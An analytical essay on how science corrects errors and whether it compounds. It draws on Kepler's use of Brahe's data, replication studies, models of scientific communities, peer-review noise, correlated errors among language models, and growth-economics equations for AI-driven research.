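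Brahe had assigned Mars to Kepler, who started with a traditional model in which the planet follows a circle centred slightly away from the Sun and its motion looks steady from a third point, the equant. After at least seventy trials by hand, Kepler could predict the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun to within 2 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 across). But he found from the planet's apparent movements above and below the plane of the Earth's orbit that the model put Mars at the wrong distances. When he moved the circle to correct the distances, the predicted directions were off by up to 8 arcminutes.

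Earlier astronomers would not have noticed such an error, since their tables could misplace Mars by whole degrees. Kepler trusted Brahe's observations enough to conclude that the circle was wrong. He next tried an egg-shaped orbit, but found by triangulation that Mars ran midway between the egg and the circle. He then rejected a curve he called "puffy-cheeked" because he had miscalculated it. That curve did fit Brahe's observations, as did the ellipse he settled on in 1605. He chose the ellipse partly because it suited his theory that a magnetic force from the Sun moves the planets.

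That theory was wrong, though it helped him reach the right curve. But without the observations, he would have had no reason to abandon the circle.

### Expensive data, cheap checks

Suppose collecting a dataset takes an amount of work *D*, and comparing one idea with it takes *c*. Testing *n* ideas takes *D* + *nc* in total, or *D*/*n* + *c* per idea. Brahe's *D* was enormous, but Kepler could spread it over every model he tried. After Mars, he used the same observations to work out the orbits of Venus, Mercury, Jupiter and Saturn, and then to prepare his tables of 1627, which cut the largest errors for Mars from about 5 degrees to about 10 arcminutes. His *c* was still high because each trial required long calculations by hand, which a computer would reduce to almost no work.

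Nielsen describes a modern parallel in his interview with Patel. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts protein shapes very well, learned from about 180,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades for several billion dollars. Nielsen regards the AI as a tiny fraction of the total investment. Talking with Tao, Patel suggests that language models could do what Kepler did and try odd relationships for twenty years, as long as they had something like Brahe's data to check each one against.

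This blurs the line between late and cheap verification. A field can make slow, costly observations once and then quickly test thousands of ideas against them. But these tests can decide between ideas only when the observations are good enough to tell them apart. *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014), a set of university lecture notes, explains that Brahe's data could not distinguish an ellipse from an off-centre circle for the other planets, so Kepler assumed ellipses there. The data also could not show that the Earth moves, because Kepler's orbits work just as well in Brahe's Earth-centred system. Kepler listed eighteen reasons to reject that system, but none was decisive.

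Kepler also stayed attached to the solids despite the data. Tao says that Kepler was disappointed to find his beautiful theory didn't quite work and moved on after years of trying to fix it, but according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, he never gave it up. In 1619 he explained the remaining misfit by proposing that God had adjusted the orbits so that the planets' speeds would form musical harmonies. Two years later he reissued the 1596 book with new notes and left the text unchanged. The scheme has no room for a seventh planet, so the discovery of Uranus in 1781 would have refuted it outright, but astronomers had lost interest in it long before then.

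### Two patterns in six planets

While working on those harmonies, Kepler found what is now called his third law. If *P* is the time a planet takes to circle the Sun, in years, and *a* is its average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, then *P*² = *a*³. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 1.524^1.5, or about 1.88, Earth years, which matches the observed length.

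Kepler had data on only six planets. In 1596 he had proposed a different formula for them, which missed one of the ratios by 13%. Tao thinks Kepler was lucky that his later formula was right, because six data points are too few to be reliable. The more formulas a person tries, the more likely it is that a wrong one will fit by accident. If each wrong formula has a 1% chance of fitting, someone who tries a hundred of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that fits.

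Bode's rule, the pattern that Neptune broke, was an accident of this kind. Johann Titius published it in 1766 and Bode took it up in 1772. For Venus and the planets beyond it, the modern form gives the distance from the Sun in astronomical units as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^*m*, where *m* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury is assigned 0.4. All six planets known at the time fit to within 5%, but astronomers had found nothing at *m* = 3. They then found three new bodies, which tested Bode's rule and Kepler's law together.

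| Body | Year of discovery | Distance by Bode's rule | Actual distance | Period by Kepler's law (years) | Actual period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 164.9 | 164.8 |

For 45 years after the discovery of Ceres, Kepler's law and Bode's rule had each passed both tests. Bode's rule had even been useful, since it led a group of European astronomers to organise a search for the missing planet in 1800. Astronomers at the time had some reasons to trust Kepler's law more. It fitted more closely, Kepler had found that it held roughly for Jupiter's four known moons, and Newton had derived it from gravitation. Nobody had a comparable explanation for Bode's rule. That was a reason to suspect the rule, but only the discovery of Neptune refuted it.

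Kepler's methods would not have protected him from the same mistake. He liked both the solids and the third law for their mathematical harmony, and he was ecstatic about both. The difference between them eventually emerged in how well each fit planets and moons that he had not used to find them.

### Natural selection and many partial checks

Newton could test his theory of gravitation with a short calculation. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are. A falling stone accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, so if gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of that rate, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's distance *r* and its period *T* of 27.3 days give its actual acceleration, 4π²*r*/*T*², which is also about 0.0027.

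Charles Darwin had nothing like this when he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In his conversation with Nielsen, Patel says that Darwin had to compile a mass of evidence in which no single piece was overwhelming. Breeders had shown how far selection could change animals. Fossils showed that life had a long history, with some intermediate forms, and voyages had shown how species were distributed around the world. Darwin took the idea that the Earth was old enough for slow change to add up from the geologist Charles Lyell. Nielsen thinks Darwin's achievement lay less in the idea of selection than in showing how much of biology it explained. Darwin's case also had a serious gap, because he didn't know about genes.

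Weak evidence can add up quickly if it is independent. Suppose each of ten findings is twice as likely if a theory is true as if it is false. One finding doubles the theory's odds, and all ten multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Findings that share a source of error count for less, and nobody can assign such exact numbers to evidence from fossils or finches. But the arithmetic shows how biologists could become confident of natural selection without running a decisive experiment.

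Patel suspects that the lack of a sharp test helps explain why Darwin's theory came nearly two centuries after Newton's, although it seems the simpler of the two. The biologist Thomas Huxley called himself stupid for not having thought of it. Patel also discusses another explanation, that the idea needed Lyell's geology and the voyages first. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at almost the same theory independently in the 1850s, which suggests that the necessary pieces had only recently come together. The Roman poet Lucretius, sometimes credited with the idea nineteen centuries earlier, imagined a single weeding-out of species in the distant past rather than a continuing process, so he probably did not have a correct theory that lacked only a test.

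Natural selection fits neither side's account neatly. Darwin and his readers used judgment to weigh a large amount of evidence, and more kept arriving, but no single decisive test settled the question.

### When nobody runs the test

An experiment that answers late corrects mistakes only if someone eventually runs it and other researchers learn the result. Much of modern science does little to ensure this. Researchers get little credit for replication, which means repeating a published study with new data. The Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer grants for replication only ten years ago, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

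The best-known attempt to measure the effects of this neglect came from psychology. About 270 researchers, organised by the psychologist Brian Nosek, repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008, and reported their results in 2015. They used the original materials where they could and consulted the original researchers about the design. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were on average about half the original size. The teams judged that 39% of the replications matched the original, the figure The New York Times (2026) reports. It also reports that when Nosek and a group of cancer biologists repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, fewer than half of the results held up.

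A much larger project, SCORE, published its findings in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the new studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the size originally reported. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%. The success rate was 49% when each paper counted equally, regardless of how many of its claims were tested. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the share of variation it accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, fell from about 6% to 1%.

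Some of that fall was to be expected, because the teams replicated only positive results, and some of those will have been partly luck. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Thirteen definitions gave rates from 29% to 75% on the same data. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that with studies of the usual size, one original and one replication often don't contain enough information to determine whether the replication succeeded. When the results of each pair were pooled, between 59% and 81% of the pairs still showed an effect, depending on the method, though its size was usually closer to the replication's. A failed replication is therefore often a sign that the original study exaggerated a real effect.

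These verdicts took a lot of work to produce, and they were also unclear. SCORE began in 2019, and the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) counts 865 researchers across the whole programme, which also studied whether people and machines can predict which claims will replicate.

A much easier check is to rerun a paper's analysis on its own data. This can catch mistakes, but it can't show that a finding is true. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that did this for 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, mostly because they could not reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and chosen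 what to leave out. So even a check that should be nearly automatic can fail when researchers don't keep or share the necessary records.

Silas Nissen, Tali Magidson, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modelled what can happen next in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016). In their model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. Journals publish the positive results but only a fraction of the negative ones. After each publication, the community updates its confidence in the claim, until it accepts the claim as fact or discards it.

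An example with conventional error rates shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a test is positive 80% of the time when a claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false. A positive result should multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and a negative result should divide them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. If the odds start even, three positive results in a row make the claim look about 4,000 times as likely to be true as false.

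Now suppose the claim is false. If journals publish everything, only 5% of the published tests are positive, and readers soon discard the claim. If journals publish one negative result in ten, the positive share rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 34%. If they publish fewer than about one in eleven, readers who take the literature at face value will, on average, become more confident in the false claim with each new paper. This can happen even if nobody cheats or makes an error.

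Nissen and his colleagues found that, in their model, false claims often became accepted facts unless journals published enough of the negative results. Making negative results easier to publish as a claim approached acceptance partly remedied this. The model is probably too pessimistic in treating each claim in isolation. Real researchers who rely on a false claim may find that their own experiments fail, which gives them a reason to re-examine it. The replication projects don't show how often this leads a field to correct itself, because they measured how many claims held up, not how much later research had depended on the ones that didn't.

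### What judgment decided in the meantime

A defender of the objection can accept all of this and reply that experimental results that arrive decades late cannot explain how scientists chose what to work on in the meantime. Kepler adopted Copernicus's system as a student because of its theoretical advantages, long before he saw Brahe's data, which would have fitted Brahe's own system equally well. Physicists built on Einstein's relativity well before anyone measured the decay of muons.

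Testing a model also took judgment. Kepler gave up a model that predicted directions to within 2 arcminutes for one that missed by 8, because the second came closer to the right distances. Earlier astronomers had accepted separate devices for a planet's longitude and latitude, but Kepler insisted on a single physical orbit that would account for both. He could use Brahe's observations to measure a model's errors, but he had to decide which errors mattered. An AI system given the same observations and told only to minimise the error in direction would have kept the first model.

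Yet the same judgment led Kepler to the solids and the musical harmonies, and nothing in how he arrived at them showed that they were mistakes. Nielsen gives a recent example. In the 1990s, physicists noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft were not quite where they should have been. This might have been the first sign of a new theory of gravity, as Mercury's orbit once was, but the accepted explanation is that the spacecraft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in the other. Nielsen says nearly all such anomalies have dull causes but, as with Neptune and Vulcan, nobody can tell beforehand which ones won't.

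The reply is therefore right that slow, expensive and partial tests contributed a great deal to progress in these cases, and that published claims become much less dependable where researchers neglect such tests. This rules out any version of the objection on which science compounded with no verification at all. A narrower version survives, because scientists repeatedly made good choices years before the evidence could fully justify them, without an instant, automatic check to guide them. If AI research is similar, a laboratory could make progress on questions that no program can grade, but it would still have to pay for slow experiments and keep a record of the ones that failed.

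## Disagreement among scientists as a check on error

Kepler never gave up his model of the planets as nested solids, and Michelson believed in the ether until he died, but astronomers and physicists as a group abandoned both ideas. A research community can correct a mistake that some of its best members never admit, because other members have different equipment and opinions, and something to gain from finding the fault.

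In the 1920s, the physicist Dayton Miller reported from Mount Wilson in California that he had detected the ether wind. Roy Kennedy and Georg Joos built their own instruments and found no wind, and in 1955 Robert Shankland and his colleagues traced Miller's readings mainly to temperature differences around his apparatus. A second instrument helps only if its errors have different causes from the first's. Suppose two instruments each give a false result 10% of the time. Both will be wrong in 1% of cases if their faults are unrelated, but in 10% if they have the same fault.

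Rivals look for faults that researchers have little reason to look for in their own work. Lorentz, a believer in the stationary ether, caught the error in Michelson's first experiment. Small minorities can also keep an idea alive until better evidence arrives. The philosopher Kitcher (1990) gives the example of continental drift in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing the idea. Most geologists accepted it only in the 1960s.

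### Dividing labour between a stronger and a weaker idea

Kitcher thinks du Toit may have been unreasonable to persist, and that geology was better off because he did. To show how both could be true, he imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray pictures, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees the X-ray method is more likely to work, so every reasonable chemist chooses it. If it is the wrong method for this molecule, the whole community fails.

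In one version of Kitcher's model, *n* people working on a method find the answer with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* determines how quickly the probability approaches *p* as people are added. Each additional person raises the probability by less than the one before. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed.

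Take ten chemists, and let *p* be 0.6 for the X-ray method and 0.3 for model-building, with *k* at 0.3 for both.

| How the chemists choose | X-ray method | Model-building | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the likelier method | 10 | 0 | 57% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 8 | 2 | 68% |
| A planner assigns them | 6 | 4 | 71% |

In the second row, the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. If all ten use X-rays, each has a 5.7% chance of the prize, but a chemist who switches alone to model-building has a 7.8% chance. After two have switched, nobody else gains by switching. By pursuing the prize, the chemists therefore move most of the way to the best division of labour for the community.

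Kitcher extends the argument to rival theories. Suppose the more likely theory has probability *q*₁ of being true and its rival has the remaining probability, *q*₂. If everyone works on the more likely theory, the community gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses *u*₁ if it is false, for an expected value of (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. If people divide their efforts and test both theories fairly, they have a probability *p* of settling the question, and settling it is worth *u*₂. Dividing is better when *pu*₂ is greater than (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. With *p* at 0.5 and *u*₂ at 80% of *u*₁, a community should divide if the odds are 55 to 45, but not if they are 90 to 10. So the argument supports continuing work on serious rivals, but not funding every unlikely theory.

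The prize mechanism is more fragile than the case for dividing labour. Kitcher points out that some methods need a critical mass of people, so one scientist who switches to such a method alone achieves nothing, and everyone may stay with the favourite. He suggests that heads of laboratories can help by moving a whole team at once. The scientists in his model also need to know each method's prospects and how many people are using it. Michael Weisberg says in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of his research, that he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how such models behave.

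### Sharing results too quickly

Unlike Kitcher's chemists, who know the odds from the start, scientists usually have to learn them from experiments, and they may stop experimenting too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this danger in 2007 in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. He describes four medical researchers who are comparing a new treatment with an old one they already understand. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists test it. The new treatment really is better, but by bad luck both get mildly discouraging results, of a kind that has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and 60% if it is worse.

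Each such result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls from 0.66 to 0.46. Everyone then returns to the old treatment, and because using it provides no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. This happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial of the new treatment.

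Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten researchers in different networks. In a ring, each researcher saw the results of two neighbours, while in a complete network everyone saw all the results. The complete networks reached a conclusion much faster but settled on the worse treatment more often. In a ring, an unlucky run of results misled only a few researchers at once, and the others kept collecting evidence.

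*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how far this result depends on Zollman's settings. In a later version of his model, the treatments worked 50% and 50.1% of the time, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it had disappeared by 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, complete networks found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and rings found it in all of them, but rings took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for complete networks.

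The best-known historical example of harm from sharing results too freely has not held up either. Philosophers often said that a misleading 1954 study led researchers to abandon the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In that study, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature of the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely dropped the bacterial hypothesis. They doubt that historians will easily find another example to replace it.

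That leaves little reason to hide results from scientists. But Rosenstock and colleagues found that the community did better in every model they examined if its members held different beliefs for a while. To achieve this, they suggest relying on researchers who are stubborn or like to explore, and on higher standards of evidence. Scientists can then see all the data without all giving up on an idea at the same time.

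### How much experts disagree

In the models, a researcher's opinion is a reasonable response to evidence, but real expert judgments also contain a lot of noise. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has measured this noise twice by sending the same papers to two independent committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 with 170 of the 1,678 submissions, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly 26% of the 170. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports disagreement on 23%.

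Those figures look modest only because the conference rejects most papers, so any two committees will agree on many rejections. According to NeurIPS, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted in 2021. The committees did better than chance, but by less than most authors would hope. If both had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rate of about 23%, they would have disagreed on about 35% of all papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the other's choices.

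In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) examined what had become of the papers seven years after the first experiment. They estimate that half the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. The scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, though higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Reviewers were apparently better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work. Citations are an imperfect proxy for merit, but these results still give poor support to the idea that a few experts can reliably identify the best papers.

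Noise in peer review does less harm when different conferences use different reviewers, because researchers can resubmit a wrongly rejected paper to reviewers who may like it. If a community always consulted the same reviewers, it would repeat the same mistakes at every conference.

Human communities sometimes come close to doing this, because a few leaders can dominate a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. This suggests that outsiders with good ideas had been reluctant to challenge the leader, and that these fields corrected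 themselves partly because the leader died.

### Would AI researchers make different mistakes?

The stubborn AI scientists that Patel calls for would help only if they were stubborn about different ideas. An AI company could run thousands of AI researchers, but many would be copies of one model. Even different models learn from much the same text and then go through similar training, so the number of researchers is a poor measure of how many independent opinions they provide.

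*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore provide less of a check on one another.

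Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, since people also fall for tempting wrong answers. Forecasting allows a rough comparison with humans. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If *N* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is equivalent to averaging those of *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.3. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to 2.1 and a large crowd to 5. The study included GPT-4o, which is now old, so the exact correlation may not apply to current systems.

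Models also propose similar research ideas. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models for new hypotheses extending each of about a hundred papers in materials science and biology. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised that only to 3.6. For biology, the increase was from 2.6 to 3.1. Bisht and colleagues suspect the cause is the stage of training that adjusts models towards answers human raters prefer, since raters tend to favour familiar ideas.

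*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared six models with the human research community and found that none produced as diverse a set of research ideas. Repetition can appear even in small groups. In a pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), an AI system proposed one research direction for each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI, and four of them received ideas that overlapped with someone else's. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) is more encouraging about later stages of research. It describes agents that carry out whole empirical studies as methodologically diverse, though vulnerable when they interpret the results.

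Shared errors are especially damaging when one model judges another. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of questions that have three wrong answers each. If its errors are independent of the other model's, it will approve about 7% of that model's mistakes, because it has to miss the same question and choose the same wrong answer. If instead it misses half of the questions that the other model misses, and chooses the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will approve 30% of the mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models as judges. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

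In a self-improvement loop, training can make a model's errors more like its judge's, because a model that a judge rewards also learns the judge's mistakes. If the improved model then becomes the next judge, those mistakes can persist across generations. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model acquired another's tendencies after training only on number sequences the other had generated. Replacing an old model with its successor might therefore do less to open up a field than the death of a leading scientist does.

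Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of the applicants were rejected by every employer. If the employers had chosen independently, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Noise in reviewing makes the NeurIPS committees look bad, but it also gives rejected ideas a second chance. If AI reviewers replaced human ones, research ideas might lose that chance and be rejected everywhere, as those applicants were.

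### Building disagreement in

A developer can respond that none of this is fixed. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who can assign every scientist to a project. A company that runs its own AI researchers actually has this power. It can order 40% of them to work on the less promising method, and they have no careers to protect. It can continue an unpopular project for as long as it is willing to pay for the computing. It can also stop groups of agents from seeing one another's early results, or require several independent failures before anyone abandons an idea.

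This would provide much of what Kitcher's model requires, because the model depends on what people work on, not what they believe. It is harder to make agents notice different mistakes. Instructions can change what agents read without changing their ideas as much. In *IdeaTaste*, agents using four of the six models cited a wider range of papers than human researchers did, up to three times as wide, when they received a topic or research frontier to work on, but their ideas were still less diverse.

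Using different models helps more if the developer chooses them well. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how much the meanings of their answers differed and by how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together, which reveals shared patterns in how they construct text. They also checked how often each pair made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests, after allowing for how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs whose text had the least in common shared about half as much excess error as the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning were almost unrelated to shared error. The study shows a correlation, so deliberately making models write differently might not make their errors more independent, but it suggests that a developer could measure which models are worth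 combining.

A developer can also ask for more ideas. Ulrich (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, found that newer models produced more diverse ideas for student products than older ones, though less diverse than people's. Generating many more ideas brought the models close to the range that people covered. This takes little effort when someone only has to describe a product, but it helps less in research if every extra idea needs an expensive experiment.

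The way a community uses AI advice matters too. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated 100 researchers who each had to make 20 yes-or-no choices about how to solve a problem. The value of each choice depended on nine others. For half the choices, researchers could ask an AI tool, which recommended whatever the most successful researcher was doing. Results improved quickly at first, but the diversity of approaches fell by 25% on average. The advice improved the final results only when those ten choices were nearly independent of the rest, and it worked best when researchers used the tool sparingly. Drawing the advice at random from the top tenth of researchers helped under much the same conditions, while tailoring it to each researcher's other choices helped under a far wider range of conditions.

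The simulated researchers always know at once whether a change is an improvement, and the tailored tool always recommends the best single change. So the model shows that a community can agree too early even when checking is instant and perfect. The model's remedy also relies on the kind of cheap verification that open-ended research lacks.

Settling a disagreement likewise requires outside evidence of who is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Geologists eventually obtained evidence from the sea floor that vindicated Du Toit's persistence, and a laboratory that keeps a dissenting group of AI researchers would still need to run the experiment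 that could prove them right.

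## What compounding requires, and whether science met it

The objection's first premise is that science compounded, meaning that earlier results made later ones easier to reach. Scientists know far more than they did in 1543, but there are also far more of them, and a large enough workforce could add to knowledge every year even if no discovery made the next one easier. Growth economists use an equation that separates these two causes.

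### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^φ

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, and d*A*/d*t* is how much researchers add to it per year. *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent λ measures how the rate of progress changes when more people work at once. People duplicate one another's work, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many people to make progress twice as fast.

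The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is above zero if earlier results help, as the telescope helped astronomers, and below zero if researchers have already made the easy discoveries and the rest are harder. Ord writes φ as 1 − β.

Any φ above zero counts as compounding, because each gain then raises the amount that the same people can add next. But compounding doesn't guarantee steady exponential growth. Suppose φ is 0.5, the number of researchers never changes, and knowledge starts out growing at 10% a year. After 20 years, the researchers know four times as much and add twice as much each year as they did at the start, so their knowledge is growing at only 5% a year.

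When φ is below 1, knowledge can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if research effort also grows, at (1 − φ)/λ times that rate. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 1, 4% annual growth in knowledge requires 2% annual growth in effort.

### Did discoveries make later ones easier?

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares progress in several industries with the number of people working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings over that period, so each needed, on average, roughly 14% more researchers than the last. If λ is 1, this implies that φ is about 0.8.

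Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises their other results before disputing the conclusion. Yields of the main US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort on them rose 6- to 24-fold. Across the whole economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity growth has slowed.

Bloom and his colleagues conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, but this depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so doubling their density again was a much larger step than the first doubling and would be expected to take more people. In an OECD example, the choice of measure reverses the conclusion. Between 1980 and 2008, research on US corn stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from around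 100 to 150. That is steady progress in bushels, but a slowdown in percentage terms, from 1.5% a year to 1%.

When constant effort produces constant steps, φ in the growth equation is zero, so earlier results neither helped nor hindered later ones. Corn yields therefore didn't compound, even on the more generous reading. Chip density did compound, although Bloom and colleagues use it as their leading example of ideas getting harder to find.

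Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity in whole economies grows more like corn yields, by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. He studied total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain, in 23 countries over 129 years. In every country, a model with fixed yearly increases predicted it better than an exponential model. In the United States, it has risen each year since the Second World War by about 2.45% of its 1947 level. Since research effort was growing quickly over the same period, constant steps would imply that φ was below zero. Philippon does find that productivity compounded in a few rare jumps, when the steps became larger in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. He links these jumps to the industrial revolutions and electricity.

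Productivity, however, measures knowledge only indirectly, because inventions raise it only after firms adopt them. The economist Teresa Fort and her colleagues counted patents instead, Asterisk reports. The average firm's patents per dollar of research have risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data are too variable to rule out no change. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, have tripled per dollar. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) criticise Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's productivity growth by the same year's researchers, since research raises productivity over many later years and knowledge goes out of date.

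Counting publications avoids the problem of adoption and gives a much longer record. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases and found that the number of publications has grown by 4.1% a year since the beginning of modern science, doubling every 17.3 years. An earlier study with the same title (2014) counted how many works from each year since 1650 appear in the reference lists of modern papers. In one of its fits, growth was 0.3% a year until about 1750, 3.1% until the late 1920s and 9.4% until about 2002. This method probably makes early science look smaller than it was, because modern authors have forgotten a lot of old work, so the acceleration may be smaller than it looks.

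More papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell. For one measure, Nielsen and Collison asked scientists to compare discoveries that had won Nobel Prizes, and the scientists rated those of the 1980s about as important as those of the 1910s. Universities reward researchers for publishing, and nobody can read everything, so the growing number of papers may make it harder for new ideas to get noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the measures of progress are flawed. For example, one that uses citations to identify disruptive research does not classify AlphaFold as disruptive.

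So the first premise is true of some fields, but the evidence doesn't show that science as a whole grew exponentially without a growing workforce. But the extra researchers may have been a product of science. According to Ord, Jones suggested that technology had let the population grow exponentially, which sustained further progress. The economist Michael Kremer found a similar loop over the past million years, in which larger populations grew faster. If they are right, much of the compounding came from knowledge supporting more people, some of whom made further discoveries.

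### When AI systems do the research

People take decades to raise and train, but an AI company can run another researcher whenever it has the computing power. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many on the same computers. Let *C* be the computing power it devotes to research, and let *A* now stand for the efficiency of its software. Then *L* = *C* · *A*, and the growth equation becomes

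d*A*/d*t* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ + φ)

If *C* stays fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ + φ − 1). Growth therefore speeds up if λ + φ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth would speed up only if φ alone were above 1.

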